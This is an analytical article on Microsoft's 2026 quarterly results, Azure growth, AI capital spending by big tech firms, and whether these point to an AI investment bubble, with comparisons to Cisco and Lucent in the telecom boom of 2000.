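Millward reported that Nadella told analysts he wanted a broad range of customers, "as opposed to like four customers who buy a lot of capacity." Nadella added that Microsoft would still take large deals if the price was right. Such deals still matter, since one large commitment may have determined whether the quarter's backlog held steady or fell.

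OpenAI still showed no sign of paying late. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO. That 20% rise is modest given that OpenAI's payments for the quarter were about two thirds above the previous year's average.

### What Microsoft expects for October to December

Microsoft will probably report its December quarter in late January 2027. Its forecasts, with some figures calculated from them, are:

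| | July–September result | October–December forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92.28 billion | $96.0–97.1 billion |
| Azure growth, constant currency | 48% | 49–50% |
| Azure revenue (calculated) | $33.2 billion | $35.9–36.2 billion |
| Capital expenditures | $45.2 billion | over $50 billion |
| Operating margin (calculated) | 50% | about 47% |
| Windows and devices revenue | −22% | down by a mid-thirties percentage |

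The Azure forecast implies that quarterly revenue will rise by only about $3 billion from the September quarter, after a rise of $3.8 billion in the quarter before, even though it looks like another acceleration. To add $3.8 billion again, Azure would have to grow about 53%. Microsoft usually beats its forecast by three points, so growth of 52% or 53% would roughly match the recent pace, and exactly 50% would suggest a slowdown.

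A result below 49% would be harder to interpret. If the rented chips were late again and customers were still waiting, the shortfall would mainly reflect a supply problem. If the chips had arrived, it would weaken the case that demand exceeds what Microsoft can supply.

Spending of over $50 billion would confirm that equipment is arriving and that Microsoft is still willing to buy it, but not that customers want the capacity, because Microsoft placed many of those orders months earlier. Another shortfall would matter little if late suppliers caused it again, but much more if Microsoft also lowered its plans for 2027.

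The forecast for costs is less encouraging. Microsoft expects direct costs to rise 26–27% from a year earlier, while revenue rises 18–19%. At the midpoints of its ranges, operating income would be about $45.2 billion, slightly less than in the September quarter, even though revenue would be $4 billion higher. Some of that decline is seasonal, and Microsoft expects operating margin to fall only slightly from a year earlier. If costs rose even faster without extra revenue, the data centers would take longer to pay for themselves.

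Bookings will almost certainly fall sharply from the December 2025 quarter, which included the OpenAI and Anthropic commitments. The fall will therefore be a poor measure of current demand.

Hood's comments on supply may be more useful than any of these growth rates. In October 2025, executives expected the supply shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*). By April 2026 they expected it to last through at least the end of the year, and in October Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. Once supply catches up, Azure's growth will depend on how much customers want to buy, which its results so far don't measure.

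## Whether the results are evidence against an AI bubble

Microsoft's results are strong evidence that businesses will pay for AI, but weaker evidence against a bubble, because sales can grow fast until just before a bubble bursts. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment behind the internet boom of the late 1990s, reported 55% revenue growth in the last quarter before its sales collapsed.

### What Reuters reported in 2025 and 2026

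In October 2025, nine months before the July results, Soni and Sophia wrote for Reuters that businesses were "still splurging on artificial intelligence services despite fears of a bubble". They were describing July to September 2025, when Azure grew 40% and Microsoft's revenue grew 18% to $77.7 billion. The July 2026 results also showed 18% revenue growth, so the quotation could easily be mistaken for a comment on them. Soni and Sophia also cited circular deals between AI companies, soaring valuations and limited evidence that AI was raising productivity as reasons for doubt.

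In the agency's July 2026 report, Sophia and colleagues instead called the results a sign that Microsoft's AI bets "were paying off". They mentioned fears that the industry was building too much capacity but never used the word "bubble". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the same text and credited Reuters, so it doesn't count as a second opinion.

Microsoft's free cash flow fell 23% in the June quarter, although the July headline described cash as still flowing from AI. Microsoft expected positive free cash flow in fiscal 2027, but it doesn't publish how much of its cash comes from AI. The "businesses" in the October sentence also include OpenAI, which supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026 and relies on investors to cover its losses.

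### How investors reacted

Microsoft announced its results after US stocks fell on July 29. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 1.5%, and the Dow Jones index dropped over 1,100 points. Associated Press' *Dow drops over 1,100 points* (2026) attributes the losses to falling technology shares and a jump in oil prices, so worry about AI spending was only part of the cause.

Reports of Microsoft's share-price gain that evening differ because reporters checked the price at different times. Huamani put it at nearly 3%, Sophia and colleagues at more than 8% after the company gave its forecasts, and SiliconANGLE at 9%. *Microsoft’s best day since 2008 leads U.S. stocks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the shares closed 15.5% higher on July 30, their best day in nearly 18 years. The wider market was recovering by then, and the S&P 500 rose 1.7%.

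*Microsoft’s stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Microsoft added about $483 billion in market value. That was the gain at the day's highest price, and it had narrowed to about $450 billion by the close.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026) attributed the rise to Azure passing $100 billion. That can have surprised few analysts, since they knew Azure had taken in $75 billion the year before and was growing by about 40%. The bigger news was that Hood predicted 45% Azure growth for the next quarter when analysts expected 41%, and that Microsoft had added 10 million Copilot seats when investors expected about 6 million, as Gerut noted.

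Investors also liked that Microsoft, unlike several rivals, didn't announce a big increase in planned AI spending. Its spending forecast for 2026 fell, but only because of the change in lease accounting.

The reactions to other results show how little a share price move says about demand for AI.

| Results | Growth of the cloud business | Share price afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 40% | −4.2% after hours |
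| Microsoft, January 2026 | 39% | about −10% the next day |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 43% | +15.5% the next day |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 37% | over +9% after hours |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | 48% | about +4% after hours, −0.2% the next day |
| Amazon, October 2026 | 39% | about −7% after hours |
| Alphabet, October 2026 | 103% | almost −13% the next day |

Microsoft's shares fell when Azure grew 40%, rose sharply when it grew 43% and fell just 0.2% when it grew 48%. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) gives the 0.2% figure; most reports covered only the previous evening's gain. Share prices respond to the difference between results and expectations, and by October investors expected a lot.

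Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the September quarter, but its shares then had their worst day ever. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) points to Google's search business, which grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Some investors fear that AI is taking users away from search. If they are right, AI could succeed as a technology and still damage the business that pays for Alphabet's data centers.

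The companies' results already differed in July. Meta's shares fell 7.95% on the day Microsoft's rose sharply, after an earnings miss increased doubts about whether Meta could make money from its AI spending. Meta has no cloud business like Azure that could rent out its chips. Alphabet has one and had reported 82% cloud growth a week earlier, but Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet’s AI spending surge tests investor patience despite strong cloud growth* that Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow had dropped below zero.

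### What Microsoft's rivals are spending

Microsoft accounts for less than a quarter of the spending that people worry about. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027.

Published spending totals for 2026 vary mostly because they cover different companies. The forecasts of those four add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives up to $828 billion for five companies, and Gerut gives more than $850 billion for a wider group of cloud providers. Soni and Sophia put the major cloud providers' 2025 spending at about $400 billion.

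This spending has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft generated about $60 billion of that, so the other three together had almost nothing left. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year.

The four companies and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases, construction and energy, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, a little under half of it for data center leases that haven't started and will run for up to 30 years.

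Adding the $3 trillion to the yearly spending forecasts would count some spending twice, because many of the commitments will become capital expenditures when the equipment arrives. But the total shows that Microsoft is not representative of the group. It had the most cash left over, and its results were the best received.

### Four claims that people call a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as an asset price well above the value of the income the asset will produce. In the AI debate, people also use the word for several other worries, and Microsoft's results bear on each differently.

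| Claim | Microsoft's most relevant figures | Whether they count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' shares are too expensive | Earnings per share up 32%; shares priced at about 25 times yearly earnings | Somewhat, but only for Microsoft |
| The industry is building too much capacity | Azure up 43% while demand exceeded supply | Yes for today's data centers, not for those that open later |
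| Borrowing would make a fall dangerous | $67.0 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2026 | Yes for Microsoft, not for weaker companies |
| AI is of little use | 30 million Copilot seats; heavier GitHub Copilot use after Microsoft began charging for it | Yes, fairly strongly |

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, wrote in his December 2025 memo *Is It a Bubble?* that some bubbles form around technologies that change the world. Investors in railways and the early internet paid for useful infrastructure, and many lost their money. Marks concluded that nobody could be sure whether AI was in a bubble, and he advised investors neither to bet everything on it nor to avoid it completely.

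### Whether the shares are too expensive

The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 that US share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. Microsoft's results are some evidence that its own shares are not overpriced, but they don't show whether the market as a whole is.

At about $451 on July 30, Microsoft's shares cost 25 times its earnings per share for fiscal 2026, or about 27 times without the gains on OpenAI and Anthropic. At their October 2025 high of $555, the shares had cost about 41 times the previous fiscal year's earnings. Even after their record one-day gain, they were much cheaper relative to profit than they had been nine months earlier, because profit had grown by about a third and the share price had fallen by about a fifth.

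Whether 25 times earnings is too much depends on future growth. Suppose an investor wants a return of 8% a year for ten years and receives about 1% a year in dividends. Earnings would have to grow about 7% a year if the shares still trade at 25 times earnings at the end, or nearly 13% a year if they trade at 15 times, as many mature companies do. Microsoft's earnings have recently grown faster than that, but few companies of its size have sustained such growth for a decade.

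The shares look more expensive relative to free cash flow, which was $67.0 billion, or only 2% of Microsoft's market value. By comparison, 30-year US government bonds yielded about 5.2% at the end of July. Buyers of the shares are counting on the data centers to produce much more cash later.

One optimistic analyst, Stefan Slowinski of the bank BNP Paribas, wrote after the July results that Microsoft was on its way to growing revenue faster than capital expenditures, and he set a target price of $549, as Gerut reported. The October figures support his view only for Azure's revenue, which grew 48% while capital expenditures rose about 30%. Microsoft's total revenue grew 19%. Capital expenditures would have risen more without late deliveries and the new lease accounting.

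Microsoft's own history is a good reason to be cautious about treating revenue growth as evidence against a bubble. Its revenue almost quadrupled between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2016, but its shares, which peaked in December 1999, did not close above that price until October 2016. Not counting dividends, people who bought at the peak waited nearly 17 years to get their money back.

### Whether the industry is building too much

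Microsoft's best evidence against overbuilding is that it sells new capacity as soon as that capacity is running. Amazon gives a similar account. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years. He also said Amazon can fund the plan.

These statements describe demand for data centers the companies ordered a year or more ago. Most of the $3 trillion in commitments is for capacity that customers can't use yet, and full use of today's chips doesn't show that customers will want the next ones.

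In the September 2026 quarter, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together brought in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, an increase of $158 billion at an annual rate. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, so by a rough calculation they are adding 27 cents of annual revenue for each dollar of spending. That is close to the 30 cents assumed in the payback test for Microsoft. At 27 cents, and with chips that last six years, the same test gives a gain of about $22 billion on each $100 billion spent.

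The estimate is crude because some of Amazon's spending is for warehouses, some of Alphabet's is for search, and some of Google Cloud's new revenue comes from selling equipment. But it suggests that the three companies' spending so far is not obviously reckless.

If the four largest spenders invest $1 trillion in 2027 and again need 27 cents of additional annual revenue per dollar, that year's spending alone will require about $270 billion in additional annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in less than half that amount in the autumn of 2026. Cloud revenue would have to grow by much more each year than it does now, and Meta would have to earn its share mostly from advertising and its own AI products.

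Analysts estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's roughly $30 billion revenue increase in fiscal 2026, Gerut reported. If that is right, and nearly all of OpenAI's $24.1 billion was for Azure, then Azure's revenue from other customers rose from about $66 billion to $80 billion, or 21%. That is healthy growth, but it is only about half the headline rate, and an industry that builds for 40% growth and gets 20% would soon have more chips than it needs.

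### Whether borrowing makes a fall dangerous

When share prices fall, the losses mostly stay with the people who bought shares with their own money, but when companies have borrowed to build, the losses can spread to their lenders and then to businesses that had nothing to do with AI.

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used this distinction in October 2025 when he compared AI with the dot-com boom. He thought a crash was possible but less likely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were paying for most of the AI investment with their own cash. AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US economic output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000.

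His argument has weakened since then. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *Financing the AI boom*, which described a shift from cash to debt in funding AI investment. Loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. Lenders were charging these companies about the same interest as other borrowers, even though share prices reflected expectations of exceptional growth. The bulletin said that lenders might be underestimating the risk, or shareholders overestimating the profits. By October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were all spending more cash than they brought in.

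Microsoft still has positive free cash flow and an AAA credit rating, but this is evidence against an AI bubble only as far as Microsoft's own finances are concerned. Some of the borrowing behind its growth appears in other companies' accounts. Smaller cloud companies borrow to buy chips that Microsoft then rents, and OpenAI depends on new funding to pay its bills. Microsoft can therefore look financially safe even if its suppliers and its largest AI customer are not.

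The IMF estimated in its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* that a moderate drop in AI share prices, combined with tighter lending, would take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth, which it otherwise expected to be 3.3%. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but far short of the 2008 crisis. A larger drop, or one after another year of borrowing, would presumably do more harm.

### Whether AI is useful enough

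Microsoft's results count most against the claim that AI is of little use. Companies have renewed and expanded their purchases for several years, and programmers kept using GitHub Copilot after GitHub began charging for each task. But sales reflect what buyers expect to gain, and in a bubble buyers expect too much. Evidence from outside Microsoft can help check whether buyers' expectations are reasonable.

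Studies of particular jobs have found productivity gains from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. New agents improved the most, while the most experienced improved little.

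The effects on whole companies have been harder to find. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and the researchers found no measurable effect on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work for hours on their own.

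More recently, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

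These answers are compatible with Microsoft's sales. A company can buy thousands of Copilot seats, often save its staff small amounts of time and still notice no change in output per employee, especially if staff use that time for work that nobody measures. The survey also came out in February, before the growth in AI agents that Microsoft reported later in 2026, so it probably understates the current effect.

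Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains the best-known pessimistic estimate. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, that companies would find it worth using for 23% of that work within ten years, and that they would save about 14% of the cost where they used it. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, worth about $200 billion a year in a $31 trillion economy.

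The 23% is his weakest input. It came from research on the cost of computer vision systems, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year. If companies found AI worth using for half of the affected work, the gain would be 1.4%, or about $450 billion a year. If they used it for all of that work, the gain would be 2.9%, or nearly $900 billion. The calculation also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which may matter more than cheaper office work.

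Even at the middle figure, AI could be very useful and still earn disappointing returns for the companies that build data centers. To justify their 2027 spending alone, they would need $270 billion of new revenue a year, or 60% of a $450 billion gain. Customers outside the United States would pay some of that, but customers everywhere will want to keep most of what they save, and competition between AI suppliers helps them do so.

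### The telecom boom of 2000

Strong sales are weak evidence against a bubble. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies raced to build networks, and their suppliers' sales rose sharply. Cisco, which sold the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, had strong sales almost until the end of the boom.

| Cisco's quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
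| July 2000 | $5.7 billion | 61% |
| October 2000 | $6.5 billion | 66% |
| January 2001 | $6.7 billion | 55% |
| April 2001 | $4.7 billion | −4% |
| July 2001 | $4.3 billion | −25% |

Cisco's growth sped up in October 2000, seven months after its share price peaked. Revenue then fell 30% in one quarter. Despite that drop, Cisco's revenue rose 18% for the fiscal year to July 2001, the same rate that Microsoft reported in July 2026. By October 2002 Cisco's shares had lost almost 90% of their value, and they didn't return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

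Cisco also had more orders than it could fill. Parts were scarce in 2000, so customers over-ordered, and Cisco committed to buying large quantities of components. When the orders disappeared, Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

Lucent, another equipment maker, relied more on lending to its customers. Its revenue grew 20% in fiscal 1999, to $38.3 billion. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of that year's revenue. One customer, the wireless internet company Winstar, had arranged to borrow up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent had already removed $679 million from its reported revenue for one quarter of 2000, partly for equipment that its distributors had not sold. By fiscal 2002, its revenue had fallen to $12.3 billion, although some of the drop came from businesses it had spun off.

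Demand grew very fast during the telecom boom, but the industry still built far too much. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that internet traffic was roughly doubling every year. Many companies had built their networks on the belief, which the telecom company WorldCom helped to spread, that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year.

One good quarter should only slightly change an investor's estimate of the chance of a bubble. Suppose she starts at 50%. She expects Microsoft to report a strong quarter 95% of the time if there is no bubble, and still 80% of the time if there is one, because bubbles last for years and burst in only one quarter. After seeing strong results, she should lower her estimate to about 46%. These numbers are guesses, but the change will be small as long as strong sales are likely in both cases.

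Microsoft finances much less of its own revenue than the telecom supplier Lucent did. It has promised to invest at most $18 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic over several years, or about 5% of one year's revenue. It also sells to a much broader group of customers. Frontier model companies supply a little over 10% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue, and most of the other customers have profitable businesses, whereas many of Lucent's borrowers were young companies that had never made a profit.

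Microsoft's shares are also far cheaper relative to profit than Cisco's were at their peak, when Cisco was worth about $550 billion, or roughly 200 times its fiscal 2000 profit. Even if Microsoft's profit stopped growing, its shares would have much less room to fall than Cisco's did.

Microsoft's strong cash flow is weaker evidence against a bubble than it seems. Cisco was profitable in 2000 and had no long-term debt, which is why it survived the crash. But its shareholders still lost most of their money because they had paid for growth that didn't come.

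Customers are keeping Microsoft's chips busy, whereas after the telecom crash, analysts estimated that less than 5% of the fiber-optic cable in the ground was carrying traffic. This is the most important difference for judging overbuilding. Duplicate orders also can't inflate Microsoft's usage-based revenue as they inflated Cisco's sales. However, some of the heaviest users are AI developers spending investors' money.

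Fiber also lasts for decades, so the cable that nobody needed in 2001 later carried video and cloud services. AI chips will probably be worth running for only about six years. If the industry builds too many, the surplus will clear sooner than the fiber surplus did, because companies can stop replacing old chips. But the chips' owners won't be able to wait 15 years for demand to catch up.
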